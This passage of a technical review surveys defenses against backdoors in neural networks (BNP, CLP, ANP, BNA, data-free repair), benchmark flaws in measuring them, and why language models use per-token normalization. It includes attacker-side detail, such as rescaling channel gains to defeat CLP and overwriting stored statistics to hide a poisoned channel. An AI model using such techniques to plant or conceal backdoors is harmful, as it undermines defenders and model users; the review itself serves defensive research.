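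The choice of threshold matters because a defender can't observe the ASR. BackdoorBench's documentation for its version of BNP, *defense.bnp*, describes an option to try a range of values for u and plot the results, as well as a fixed value for the final model. A researcher who has the trigger can see from the plot which value works best, but a defender without it sees only how clean accuracy changes and has to trust the default.

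The most extensive independent test of BNP is in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* by Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024). They used the same toolkit to compare 16 defenses against eight attacks on three datasets and four architectures, with poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. They gave the defender 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class and repeated each test with ten random selections. They set u = 3 for BNP throughout, including on Tiny-ImageNet, where Zheng and colleagues had used 4.

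BNP had a low median ASR and rarely reduced clean accuracy by much. But its results had what Dunnett and colleagues call a heavy tail, meaning that a substantial number of backdoors survived. BNP performed about as well as fine-pruning, the 2018 method that removes dormant neurons and then briefly retrains the network. None of the newer pruning methods had better median performance than fine-pruning.

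BNP's performance depended heavily on the attack. It did well against BPP, which reduces the number of colors in the image, but worse against Blended than any other method in the comparison. In the original experiments, it had cut Blended's success rate from over 99% to 2.71% and 0.85%. Wu and colleagues also found Blended hard to remove on all four of their datasets and with all the defenses they compared, so the difficulty isn't specific to BNP. Dilution can't explain it, because the trigger covers the whole image. Such a trigger may produce a moderate response in many channels. Their scores would then raise the layer's mean and standard deviation, and few of them would stand out.

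BNP's success also varied with the architecture. The amount of clean data hardly mattered, which agrees with the original test with ten images. Dunnett and colleagues found that the poisoning rate had little effect on most methods. BNP's signal should weaken quickly as poisoning becomes rarer, but their lowest rate was 1%, so they didn't test the rates at which the signal should disappear.

A repaired network with a low ASR may still mislabel triggered images, assigning them to wrong classes other than the attacker's. Dunnett and colleagues therefore measured recovery accuracy, the share of triggered images that the repaired network labels correctly. For most methods, including BNP, results varied much more on this measure than on clean accuracy. Zheng and colleagues don't report recovery accuracy.

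Inputs other than the original trigger may also activate the backdoor. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) tested two other repair methods, BAN and neural attention distillation (NAD), on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. After BAN, the original BadNets trigger worked on 11.73% of images, but alternative triggers worked on 80.88%. After NAD, the figures were 8.92% and 63.38%. The alternative triggers' success may not come entirely from the backdoor, because optimized patterns can fool healthy networks too. The paper's results don't include BNP, but the original tests of BNP measured only the original trigger, so they would have missed a backdoor that other triggers could still activate.

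### How well the premises hold

The evidence that some neurons carry the backdoor is good for simple attacks. Zheng and colleagues counted how many neurons they had to prune to bring the ASR below 10%. With BNP, in a network with thousands of channels, they had to prune two for Blended, three for BadNets and six for Refool, but 71 for the clean-label attack. *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2023) also found few backdoor neurons overall, but more of them for complex attacks such as clean-label and WaNet.

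How concentrated a backdoor is may also depend on the architecture. In VGG-19, which lacks ResNet's shortcut connections, Wu and colleagues found that triggers that vary from image to image activated a smaller share of the neurons' responses. They suggest the backdoor is more scattered there. A scattered backdoor would be a poor target for BNP, which fits the uneven results across architectures.

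The premise that all other neurons ignore the trigger is doubtful. Dunnett and colleagues cite measurements for a related pruning method, in which most filters responded to the trigger at least a little and formed a continuum instead of two separate groups. A threshold can still identify the filters that respond most strongly, but the filters below it may be enough to keep the backdoor working.

Dunnett and colleagues also object that Zheng and colleagues demonstrate the mismatch for only one filter and don't show the distribution of scores across all layers. The objection is fair, although the original work plots scores for several selected layers. In these plots, BNP found the neurons whose pruning mattered most, along with some that mattered little. The scores in one late layer reached about 0.8 for Blended but only about 0.002 for BadNets. We would expect this difference if averaging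 over locations dilutes a small patch but not a trigger that covers the image. BNP could still remove BadNets because it compares each score with the others in the layer, and the healthy channels' scores were even lower.

The assumption that the clean images match the training data has been tested only mildly. Zheng and colleagues replaced only 10% of the defender's CIFAR-10 images with distorted ones, for example images with artificial snow or changed colors. BNP still reduced the ASR of BadNets to below 2%, but clean accuracy fell to as low as 90.99%, compared with 93.60% without the distorted images. This drop is consistent with the mismatch making healthy channels look suspicious.

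The premise about the stored statistics held in the original experiments by design. Zheng and colleagues trained on the poisoned data until the end and gradually lowered the learning rate toward zero, so the weights hardly changed during the last batches, which supply most of the stored values. In practice, whoever supplies a checkpoint also supplies its stored statistics. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) also studies attacks designed to leave little trace in a model's parameters.

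### What the reported loss of accuracy measures

A defense that prunes or retrains a network changes its accuracy whether or not the network has a backdoor. Papers on backdoor defenses usually report how much clean accuracy the poisoned network loses and attribute that loss to removing the backdoor, but Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) show in *TARE* that this is often wrong. To measure the defense's general effect, they train a twin of the poisoned network with the same settings and random seed but almost no poison, and apply the same defense to it. They call the twin's accuracy loss the tare, after the container weight that is subtracted on a scale. Abad and colleagues had already recommended this kind of comparison.

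The toolkit doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero, so the twins contain up to ten poisoned images. Xu and colleagues use a twin only if the trigger works less than 5% of the time. They then split the reported loss into two parts:

reported loss = tare + additional loss on the poisoned network

On CIFAR-10 with BadNets, the poisoned networks lost 1.01 points on average after fine-tuning and the twins lost 0.13, so the poisoned networks' additional loss was 0.88 points. With SAU, a defense that retrains the network on artificial triggers, the poisoned networks lost 1.39 points and the twins lost 2.70, so the additional loss was negative. The twins lost between 0.13 and 5.70 points under seven of the eight defenses, and the eighth ruined them.

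Subtracting the tare doesn't isolate the accuracy lost by removing the backdoor either. Before any defense, the poisoned networks were already 2.06 points less accurate than their twins, and a defense may reverse part of that difference. Xu and colleagues therefore report the tare next to the usual figure and leave that figure uncorrected. The loss also depends on the amount of clean data. Fine-pruning lowered a healthy network's accuracy by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points with all of it.

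Xu and colleagues also found a flaw in BackdoorBench that can make a defense appear to improve a model. For three attacks, WaNet, BPP and input-aware, the toolkit's settings keep the learning rate constant throughout training. This leaves the networks undertrained, so a defense that includes further training raises their accuracy. They showed that the schedule caused the apparent gain by swapping the learning-rate schedules of WaNet and BadNets and changing nothing else. The average tare of fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD went from −1.84 to +0.78 points on the WaNet twins and from +0.50 to −2.08 on the BadNets twins.

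BackdoorBench's summary score hides such gains. It combines the fall in ASR and the loss of accuracy, both as fractions:

score = (max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, loss of accuracy) + 1) / 2

A defense that does nothing scores 0.5, and BNP's original result for BadNets on CIFAR-10 scores 0.99. If accuracy rises, the second term is zero, so an undertrained network looks like one that the defense repaired without losing accuracy. Xu and colleagues read 48 papers that propose defenses and found two that base a claim of no accuracy loss on these undertrained networks. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses the same score and leaves out some combinations of attack and dataset because of other problems with BackdoorBench's data.

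Xu and colleagues did not run BNP. BNP involves no further training, so it can't produce the kind of gain they found for fine-tuning, but the undertrained networks could still affect its results. With a constant learning rate, the weights keep changing until the end of training, so the stored statistics lag behind them and even healthy channels have higher scores. Dunnett and colleagues used BackdoorBench's default settings for all attacks, which makes it hard to compare BNP's good result against BPP with its poor result against Blended.

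A defender who doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor needs to know how much accuracy the defense would remove from a clean model. If the probability of a backdoor is p, the expected loss of accuracy is (1 − p) times the loss on a clean model plus p times the loss on a poisoned one. Most published figures for BNP, such as the 0.26-point loss for BadNets on CIFAR-10, cover only poisoned models. By the threshold calculation, BNP prunes more healthy channels in a layer without a backdoor neuron than in one with a conspicuous backdoor neuron, so a clean model could well lose more accuracy than the published figures show.

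## Other uses of activation statistics in vision defenses

BNP uses the stored means and variances to decide which channels to prune. Other defenses for image classifiers use activation statistics to cancel the trigger's effect or to generate substitute training images. Some use the batch-norm layer mainly because its scale and shift are convenient to change. In a network without batch norm, defenses that need the stored statistics as a record of the training data would stop working, while the others could use another part of the network.

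### Shifting triggered activations back

Batch normalization alteration (BNA) cancels a neuron's response to the trigger instead of pruning the neuron. Li, Xiang and colleagues first described it in *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* and also present it in *Correcting the distribution of batch normalization signals for Trojan mitigation* (2025).

Because batch norm subtracts the stored mean from every value, changing that mean can cancel a shift. In the two-Gaussian example with ρ = 10% and Δ = 4, the layer turns a typical clean value into −0.26 and a typical triggered value into 2.3. If the defender raises the stored mean from 0.4 to 4.4, the triggered value also becomes −0.26, so the later layers receive the same input as they would for a clean image.

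The trigger may also change the standard deviation of the channel's values from σ to τ. The corrected stored mean and standard deviation are then

μ* = μ + Δ − (τ/σ)(μ − μₛ)

σ* = (τ/σ)σₛ

The published formula multiplies the stored variance by τ/σ, but the two distributions match only if that ratio is squared, as it is here.

Li and colleagues also prove that a partial correction gives a partial benefit for two classes of Gaussian inputs and a network with one hidden layer, batch norm and no nonlinearity. They use α to vary the stored values from fully corrected (α = 0) to original (α = 1). As α rises, the share of triggered inputs that the network assigns to their true class falls steadily. The proof assumes that the network classifies more than half of each class correctly, that the attack succeeds more than half the time and that τ is no larger than σ.

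When τ = σ, the network's score for the true class minus its score for the target class changes linearly with α, and its spread stays the same. The average difference is positive at α = 0, because the triggered inputs then have the same distribution as clean ones, and negative at α = 1, because the attack works. The average difference therefore falls steadily as α increases, and the share of correct answers falls with it. This result supports the method less strongly in deep networks, where activations aren't Gaussian and correcting each neuron separately may not restore the way neurons vary together.

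The defender doesn't know the trigger, so BNA has to estimate it first:

1. For each pair of classes, search for the smallest change that makes the network move clean images from one class to the other. If a pair needs an unusually small change, treat that change as an estimate of the trigger.
2. Add the estimated trigger to clean images.
3. For each neuron, starting in the first layer, compare the histogram of its values on the clean images with the histogram on the triggered ones. Adjust a shift, a scale and two clipping limits until the histograms are as close as possible.
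4. Keep both versions of the network. Run the corrected version only if the original outputs the suspected target class. If the two disagree, use the corrected version's answer and flag the input as triggered.

In a network with batch norm, the stored mean and standard deviation serve as the shift and scale. BNA changes fewer than 10,000 of these statistics in a ResNet-18 and leaves its roughly 11 million trainable parameters unchanged. The defender needs both the original and the corrected network because the correction suits only triggered images. For example, with a stored mean of 4.4, the correction would change a typical clean value of 0 to −2.8.

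The table shows results in percent for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where the defender has 1,000 clean images. SIG adds faint stripes to the whole image.

| Attack | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Recovery accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, one target | 95.73 | 1.39 | 91.22 | 90.32 | 88.35 |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 86.58 | 1.89 | 91.21 | 89.51 | 88.41 |
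| WaNet, one target | 91.53 | 0.41 | 90.32 | 89.45 | 85.30 |
| Clean-label | 93.04 | 5.94 | 90.62 | 89.67 | 80.57 |
| Blended | 97.31 | 12.83 | 92.64 | 89.42 | 62.52 |
| SIG | 99.91 | 1.58 | 92.66 | 87.16 | 33.57 |

BNA restored the correct label for most triggered images when the trigger was a small patch or a slight warp. It did worse with patterns that cover the image. After the repair, the model almost never assigned images with the SIG trigger to the attacker's class, but it still mislabeled two thirds of them.

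BNA needs little clean data because it adjusts few numbers. With ten images per class, it reduced the ASR of BadNets to 1.85%. Neural Cleanse, which also estimates the trigger but then retrains the whole network, left an ASR of 25.31%. BNA also leaves a clean model unchanged unless the first step raises a false alarm. In step 4, it flagged 92% to 99.7% of triggered images, depending on the attack, along with 6% to 20% of the clean images from the target class.

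BNA takes its clean reference from histograms that the defender measures, and it overwrites the batch-norm layer's stored values, so it does not need the layer's record of the training data. Li and colleagues note that a defender can insert a batch-norm layer into a trained network that has none, but they tested only networks that already had one. The estimated trigger is harder to replace, because without it the defender has nothing to correct.

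### Generating images from the stored statistics

A defender with no clean images can try to generate some. Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, introduced DeepInversion, which starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels while the network's weights stay fixed. The pixels have to satisfy three conditions: the network should assign the image to a chosen class, the image should be reasonably smooth, and the activations should match the stored statistics. The loss for the third condition is

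L = Σ ‖m(x) − μₛ‖ + Σ ‖v(x) − σₛ²‖

Here m(x) and v(x) are the vectors of per-channel means and variances that a batch of generated images x produces in one layer. The double bars denote the length of a vector, and the sums run over all batch-norm layers.

Yin and colleagues tested the images by using them for distillation, in which a new network, the student, learns to copy the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. The teacher was a ResNet-34 with 95.42% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A student trained on images that satisfied only the first condition reached 13.61%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Adding the smoothness condition raised this to 29.98%, and also matching the stored statistics raised it to 91.43%. The two stored numbers per channel therefore contain a lot of usable information about the training data, at least in combination with the network's weights.

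Guan and colleagues built a backdoor defense on this loss. They generate images from the poisoned network, estimate the trigger on them and then look for the neurons that make the estimated trigger work. They rank the neurons by Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a joint result among players. A neuron's Shapley value is the average drop in ASR when it is removed, taken over all possible orders of removing the neurons. This accounts for neurons that work together, which testing one neuron at a time can miss. There are too many orders to try them all, so the method samples some and tends to remove the most suspicious neurons early. When only generated images are available, it also computes Shapley values for accuracy and prunes neurons that matter for the trigger but not for the normal task.

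Without any real images, the method lowered the attack success rate (ASR) of BadNets on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 0.90%, while clean accuracy fell from 86.51% to 83.04%. On CIFAR-100, the ASR fell from 99.98% to 0.89% and clean accuracy from 62.08% to 59.51%. In a similar CIFAR-10 test with one real image per class, accuracy fell by only 0.42 points, so the generated images were usable but worse than real ones.

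The generated images alone don't explain the success. With the same images, fine-pruning reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 27.27%, and Neural Cleanse left an attack success rate of 56.71%. Guan and colleagues report no results for repairs using images generated without the batch-norm term, so how much the stored statistics contribute to the defense is unknown.

A generated image could also contain the trigger. *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* (Hong, Zeng et al., 2023) tested distillation from networks with ten different backdoors. Students trained on clean CIFAR-10 images inherited none of them. Each of three methods that use synthetic or unrelated images passed between three and eight of the backdoors to the student with an ASR above 90%.

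Hong and colleagues identify two ways a backdoor can pass from teacher to student. The first is through the generated images. Some methods search for images on which teacher and student disagree as much as possible, and because only the teacher reacts to the trigger at first, the search can produce images that contain something similar. The second is through the teacher's outputs. One of the three methods instead used patches of a single unrelated photograph, which had no trigger, and some backdoors still passed to the student, so the outputs must also transmit them. An extended version of DeepInversion adds a disagreement term that raised the student's accuracy from 91.43% to 93.26%. If the teacher is poisoned, this term may also raise the risk of reproducing the trigger.

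Data-free repair is also possible without stored statistics. In *DHBE*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2023) distill the poisoned network into a student, using images chosen because the two networks disagree on them. At the same time, they search for small image changes that strongly affect the student's output and train it to ignore them. They report that this removed all the patch triggers they tried on CIFAR-10 and lowered accuracy by less than 1%. The method assumes that the trigger is small.

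In *Turning a Curse into a Blessing*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2022) obtained their images from a generator trained on other, clean data, and found no triggers in them. But realistic images weren't enough. On traffic signs, repairing the network with nearly perfect generated images left an average ASR more than ten times as high as repairing it with real ones. The repair method searches for a pattern that changes the network's predictions, then trains the network to ignore it. If the predictions on the generated images are fragile, the search finds some other weakness instead of the trigger. When they gave more weight to stable predictions during generation, the ASR after repair fell from 27% to 2%.

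Without batch norm, DeepInversion's matching loss works only if someone recorded the activation statistics separately during training. The methods of Yan and colleagues and Chen and colleagues don't need batch norm, because their images come from disagreement between networks or from a separate generator.

### Imitating the poisoned statistics

Guan and colleagues treat the stored statistics as an approximate description of clean data, whereas *PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) treats them as evidence of the poisoning. *PBP* repairs malware classifiers. The attacker's trigger is a set of program features that makes the classifier label malware as harmless.

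The defender trains a new network from scratch on a small clean dataset to classify the programs correctly and to match the activation means and variances recorded in the suspect network's batch-norm layers. The clean data alone would not produce those statistics, so the new network has to change to imitate them. The method marks the neurons with the largest gradients during this training as probable backdoor neurons. It then adds random noise to the suspect network's weights and fine-tunes that network on clean data, reversing the updates for the marked neurons in every second round.

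In the paper's text, the new network imitates the stored statistics, but the formula computes both networks' statistics on the current batch. If that batch is clean, its statistics would leave out the triggered programs' direct contribution to the stored mean and variance, and the explanation depends on that contribution. The difference matters for a network without batch norm, where a defender can always compute batch statistics but has no stored ones to use.

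PBP's results are good, but not as good as the "almost 0%" attack success rate (ASR) in the abstract. On EMBER, a dataset of Windows programs, PBP reduced the ASR from about 99% to between 15% and 18%, while accuracy fell from about 99% to 96.5%. Five forms of ordinary fine-tuning left the ASR at 99% or higher. On AndroZoo, a collection of Android apps, PBP left an ASR between 0.9% and 13.3%. When 2% of the training data were poisoned, two of the simpler methods did better on AndroZoo, leaving an ASR of at most 0.03%, compared with 4.73% for PBP.

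Varying the poisoning rate between 0.5% and 5% made little difference on EMBER. A malware classifier of this kind has no feature maps. Each program contributes one value per neuron, so averaging over locations can't dilute the trigger's effect as it does in images.

### The stored variance as part of a weight

At inference, batch norm multiplies each channel by γ/√(σₛ² + ε) and adds a constant. A defender can therefore treat the stored variance as part of the channel's weights and look for a backdoor in those weights without any data. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) does this with channel Lipschitzness pruning (CLP). Zheng and Tang also led the work on BNP.

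A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that caused it. A small trigger that produces a large response in a channel implies that the channel has a high constant. The exact constant is hard to compute, but there is an upper bound. If F is the function from the image to channel k of layer l, then

Lip(F) ≤ ‖wₖ‖ · s(W₁) · s(W₂) · … · s(Wₗ₋₁)

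Here wₖ contains the channel's own weights, and s(W) is the spectral norm of an earlier layer's weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The constants multiply because each layer can amplify a change the previous layer has already amplified. ReLU adds no factor because it never increases the distance between two values.

All channels in a layer share the factors from the earlier layers, so CLP compares only the channels' own weights. For a convolution, it arranges a channel's weights in a matrix and takes that matrix's spectral norm, which is quick to compute but only approximates the factor in the bound. With batch norm included, the score of channel k is

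cₖ = s(Wₖ) · |γₖ| / √(σₛ² + ε)

Within each layer, CLP then applies BNP's threshold, the average score plus u standard deviations, with u = 3 for CIFAR-10 and u = 5 for Tiny-ImageNet.

Poisoning should affect the two scores in opposite ways. In the two-Gaussian example with ρ = 10%, the increase in the stored variance provides most of the BNP signal but divides the channel's CLP score by 1.56. An attacker who overwrites the stored values with clean ones would prevent BNP from detecting the channel but raise its CLP score. CLP also works after the batch-norm layers are merged into the convolutions, but BNP does not.

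On CIFAR-10, Zheng and colleagues used CLP to reduce the average ASR of seven attacks from 98.72% to 2.81%, while average accuracy fell from 94.03% to 93.36%. On Tiny-ImageNet, the ASR fell from 97.47% to 1.89% and accuracy from 63.43% to 62.39%. The input-aware attack was the hardest to remove, with an ASR after pruning of 9.88% on CIFAR-10 and 8.70% on Tiny-ImageNet. CLP took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor.

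In tests with poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, the ASR after CLP pruning never exceeded 10.04%. The published results for 1% and 10% appear to be swapped, since the main results for 10% reappear under 1%, but this doesn't affect the overall finding. CLP should also work at low poisoning rates as long as the network still learns a strong response to the trigger.

The choice of the threshold u matters more, since the best value for VGG-16 was about 9, which didn't work for the other architectures. Chen and colleagues also object that a trigger can cause a large response even in a channel of ordinary sensitivity if it changes the image a lot. The objection is sound in principle, although CLP reduced the ASR of Blended, which changes the whole image, to 1.90% on CIFAR-10.

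An attacker who knows about CLP can easily counter it. In a plain stack of layers with ReLU, they can divide a channel's γ and β by ten and multiply the next layer's weights for that channel by ten. The network's outputs stay exactly the same, but the channel's score falls to a tenth of its original value. Scores in the next layer rise, but the increase may be spread across many channels, so no single channel necessarily stands out.

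CLP needs the stored variance only because batch norm makes it part of the effective weight. Without batch norm, the defender can compute the score from the weights alone, so weight-based detection is also an option for vision transformers.

### Perturbing and scaling neurons

In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) introduce adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), which changes each neuron's weights and bias by a small percentage, choosing the changes that most increase the network's error on clean images. Poisoned networks failed under smaller changes than clean ones, and most of their errors assigned images to the attacker's target class even though no trigger was present. Wu and Wang explain that a backdoor neuron is barely active on clean images, but the right changes can activate it without the trigger. Unlike BNP, ANP doesn't compare distributions,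 and it performed somewhat worse in most of BNP's original tests.

ANP uses this sensitivity to decide what to prune. It gives every neuron a mask m between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights, and learns the masks by minimizing

αL(m) + (1 − α) max L(m + δ)

L is the error on clean images, δ is the set of small changes to the neurons, and the maximum is over all changes up to a fixed size. The first term preserves accuracy, and the second favors networks that the changes can't easily disrupt. ANP then prunes the neurons whose masks are below a threshold. A ResNet-18 has only 4,810 neurons to mask, so 500 clean images are enough to learn the masks.

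Batch norm interferes with this procedure because standardizing a channel by its own batch statistics can cancel ANP's changes. Suppose a channel produces the value 5 in a batch with mean 3 and variance 1. The layer standardizes this value to 2. If ANP increases the channel's weights and constant by 20%, the value becomes 6, the mean 3.6 and the standard deviation 1.2, so the result is still 2. Wu and Wang therefore apply the changes and masks to γ and β, which come after the standardization. The cancellation occurs only when the layer uses batch statistics. With a stored mean of 2 and a stored variance of 4, the same 20% increase would raise the output from 1.5 to 2.

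In the original tests, ANP reduced the average ASR of six attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.6% to 1.2% and lowered accuracy by 1.47 points. Other researchers had less success. Li and colleagues gave it twice as many clean images, but the SIG attack still succeeded on 94.51% of triggered images, compared with 0.28% in the original tests. On a clean ResNet-18, ANP lowered accuracy by 18.77 points. The method seems to depend heavily on its settings, which a defender can't tune without knowing the ASR.

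*IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses γ and β to detect triggered inputs instead of repairing the network. It makes several copies of the network and multiplies both parameters by 1.5 in the last batch-norm layers, scaling more layers in each successive copy. For every input, it averages the confidence that the copies assign to the original network's answer and rejects the input as triggered if the average is above a threshold. In a poisoned network, confidence drops for clean images as more layers are scaled but stays nearly constant for triggered ones. In a clean network, it drops at almost the same rate for both.

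Hou and colleagues support this with a theorem. If the activations after a batch-norm layer follow a mixture of Gaussians, then scaling γ and β can make them arbitrarily large, and beyond a certain size a poisoned network assigns every input to the target class. Clean images from other classes therefore lose their original label, while triggered images keep the target label they already had. By the same reasoning, clean images from the target class should also keep their label, so they are the most likely false alarms.

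Neither ANP nor IBD-PSC uses the stored mean and variance as evidence about the training data. ANP is simpler without batch norm, which cancels out a change to a neuron's weights. IBD-PSC needs learned scales that it can increase. LayerNorm and RMSNorm also have these, but the method's theorem and experiments concern batch norm.

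## Why language models store no running activation statistics

Normalization layers in language models also compute averages, but each average covers the features of a single token, and the layer discards it after use.

### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, kept batch norm's formula but changed which numbers go into the mean and variance. If a token's vector has d features, x₁ to x_d, LayerNorm computes

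m = (x₁ + … + x_d) / d

v = ((x₁ − m)² + … + (x_d − m)²) / d

yᵢ = γᵢ(xᵢ − m) / √(v + ε) + βᵢ

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed a simpler layer, RMSNorm. It doesn't subtract the mean, and in its usual form it has no β:

r = √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d + ε)

yᵢ = γᵢxᵢ / r

This example uses a token with the four features (9, 1, 3, 3) and ignores ε, γ and β. The mean is 4 and the variance is (25 + 9 + 1 + 1)/4 = 9, so LayerNorm subtracts 4, divides by 3 and returns (1.67, −1, −0.33, −0.33). The mean of the squares is (81 + 1 + 9 + 9)/4 = 25, so RMSNorm divides by 5 and returns (1.8, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6).

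If the next token is (18, 2, 6, 6), LayerNorm computes a new mean of 8 and a new standard deviation of 6, and RMSNorm divides by 10. Each returns the same vector as it did for the first token, without using anything computed for that token. A batch-norm layer would compute statistics separately for each feature. For the first feature, it would pool the 9 and the 18 with the values from all the other tokens in the batch, then blend the mean and variance of the pooled values into that feature's stored mean and variance.

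Saving LayerNorm's statistics would not produce the same record, because each mean and variance describes a whole vector. Averaging them over training would give one pair of numbers for the entire layer, and that pair couldn't show which feature responds to a trigger.

RMSNorm layers store only a gain, γ, for each feature, and LayerNorm layers also store a bias, β. LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta, has 32 blocks and 4,096 features per token, according to Zhu and colleagues. With two RMSNorm layers per block and one at the end, it stores 266,240 gains, about 0.004% of its parameters. Using batch norm in the same places would add 532,480 stored means and variances, so storage space isn't the reason for leaving them out.

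### The gain is a weight

The gain has one value per feature and changes throughout training, so it could look like a substitute for the missing record. But gradient descent sets it. Zhang and Sennrich derive the gradient, which for plain gradient descent gives the update

γᵢ ← γᵢ − η Σ eᵢzᵢ

Here zᵢ is the normalized value of feature i, eᵢ is the rate at which the loss changes with the layer's output for that feature, η is the learning rate, and the sum runs over the tokens in the batch. The raw size of the activations does not appear in the formula. For the first feature in the example, RMSNorm gives z = 1.8 whether the raw value was 9 or 18.

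The update also depends on the error. Suppose two tokens both have z = 1.8, with errors e = 0.1 and e = −0.1. Their contributions cancel and the gain does not change, although the feature was high both times. A running mean would have moved toward the high values regardless of the error.

The training data don't determine the gain's final value. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the gain and bias can be merged into the neighboring weights. As with batch norm's γ, anyone can also rescale the gain and compensate in the next layer's weights without changing the model's behavior. Poisoned data can alter a gain, as they can alter any weight, but a defender who wants to use this has to compare the model's weights with other weights.

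### Why designers chose per-token statistics

Ba and colleagues were considering recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and apply the same weights at each step. In these networks, batch norm would need separate stored statistics for every position, and would have none for positions beyond the longest training text. This objection is weaker for transformers, which process all the positions of a training text at once. *PowerNorm* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2020) pooled all the words in a batch, regardless of position.

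Batch size is a more lasting problem for batch norm. Developers split the training of a large model across many machines, each of which may hold only a few texts. Batch norm must then either use small, noisy samples or exchange statistics between machines at every step, as Shen and colleagues did for their larger translation model. LayerNorm avoids this problem because it can work with a single text.

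LayerNorm also performs the same computation in training and in use. When a language model generates one token at a time, each feature has only one value, so the batch mean equals that value and standardization would always return zero. A model with batch norm therefore depends on its stored statistics during generation, and they have to suit whatever text the user enters. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a textbook, names independence from the batch as a key advantage of LayerNorm, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) calls it convenient for typical language tasks.

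Pooling also leaks information in a model trained to predict the next word, because the batch statistics include values from later words in the same text, which should be hidden from the model. The leak is small when a batch contains thousands of words, but LayerNorm avoids it entirely.

Language models later moved from LayerNorm to RMSNorm for speed. In one of Zhang and Sennrich's translation tests, 1,000 training steps took 501 seconds with RMSNorm and 665 with LayerNorm, and the translations were about equally good. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) reports that most openly available language models released after 2023 use RMSNorm, including the LLaMA, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families.

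### What happens when a transformer uses batch norm

These are reasons of convenience. Researchers have also asked whether batch norm works in transformers at all, and they disagree about what goes wrong.

Shen and colleagues measured the distance between the statistics of single batches and the running averages in a network's first batch-norm layer. The distance was close to zero in a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. In a transformer trained to translate German into English, it was orders of magnitude larger, with extreme outliers, and the distance between the variances grew during training. The gradients passing through the batch statistics had similar outliers. They conclude that these fluctuations make training unstable, and add that the fluctuations make the running averages a poor match for new text.

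Wang and colleagues found nothing wrong with the training. On the same translation data, the loss on the training set fell faster with batch norm than with LayerNorm. Performance on held-out text dropped behind only after about seven passes through the data. They therefore blame the switch from batch statistics to stored ones at inference. They also object that a plain distance depends on the scale of the activations, and they define two relative measures:

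mean discrepancy = average of ‖m − μₛ‖ / ‖σₛ‖

variance discrepancy = average of ‖√v − σₛ‖ / ‖σₛ‖

The vectors m and v contain each feature's mean and variance in the batch, while μₛ and σₛ contain the overall means and standard deviations. The average runs over batches. Despite its name, the second measure compares standard deviations. At the end of training, the two discrepancies, averaged over all batch-norm layers, were 0.8% and 0.9% in a ResNet-18 and 2.8% and 4.1% in the translation transformer. The paper's appendix gives 7.1% instead of 4.1% for what appears to be the same transformer.

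Some of this is sampling error. The translation batches held up to 4,096 tokens, and if those were independent and Gaussian, sampling error would be about 1.6% for the mean and 1.1% for the standard deviation. The measured mean fluctuates less than twice as much as this, while the standard deviation fluctuates about four times as much, or more than six times if the appendix is right. Occasional tokens with extreme values would explain the larger excess in the standard deviation, since they affect a variance much more than a mean.

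Wang and colleagues have good evidence that the discrepancy matters. When they replaced three to six LayerNorm layers with batch norm, translation quality fell as the discrepancy in the last of these layers rose. They also added a penalty to the training loss that pulls the batch statistics toward the running ones. On the German-to-English task, this raised the BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches human ones, from 34.0 to 35.5, the same as with LayerNorm. On a larger English-to-German dataset, the penalty raised the score from 25.0 to 26.5, still below LayerNorm's 27.3.

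Another of their experiments suggests that the stored statistics aren't the whole problem, because using batch statistics at test time didn't consistently help. It raised the score from 34.0 to 35.2 for post-norm transformers, which normalize the residual stream after each addition. But it lowered the score from 34.8 to 32.9 or less for pre-norm transformers, which normalize only the input to attention and to the MLP. Recomputing the stored values with two more passes through the data changed little in either case, so stale averages didn't cause the problem.

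### Batch norm can beat LayerNorm

Both groups also tested language modeling on two small datasets, Penn Treebank (PTB) and WikiText-103. The score is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. In the table, 2020 refers to Shen and colleagues, who propose the PowerNorm layer, and 2022 to Wang and colleagues.

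| Test | Experiment | LayerNorm | Batch norm | PowerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English (BLEU, higher is better) | 2020, pre-norm | 35.5 | 34.4 | 35.9 |
| | 2022, pre-norm | 35.5 | 34.8 | 35.6 |
| | 2022, post-norm | 35.5 | 34.0 | 35.6 |
| PTB (perplexity, lower is better) | 2020, pre-norm | 53.2 | 60.7 | 47.6 |
| | 2022, pre-norm | 54.5 | 45.9 | 59.8 |
| | 2022, post-norm | 53.2 | 45.9 | 49.8 |
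| WikiText-103 (perplexity, lower is better) | 2020, pre-norm | 20.9 | 27.2 | 17.9 |
| | 2022, pre-norm | 24.6 | 17.8 | 20.9 |
| | 2022, post-norm | 20.9 | 17.2 | 21.0 |

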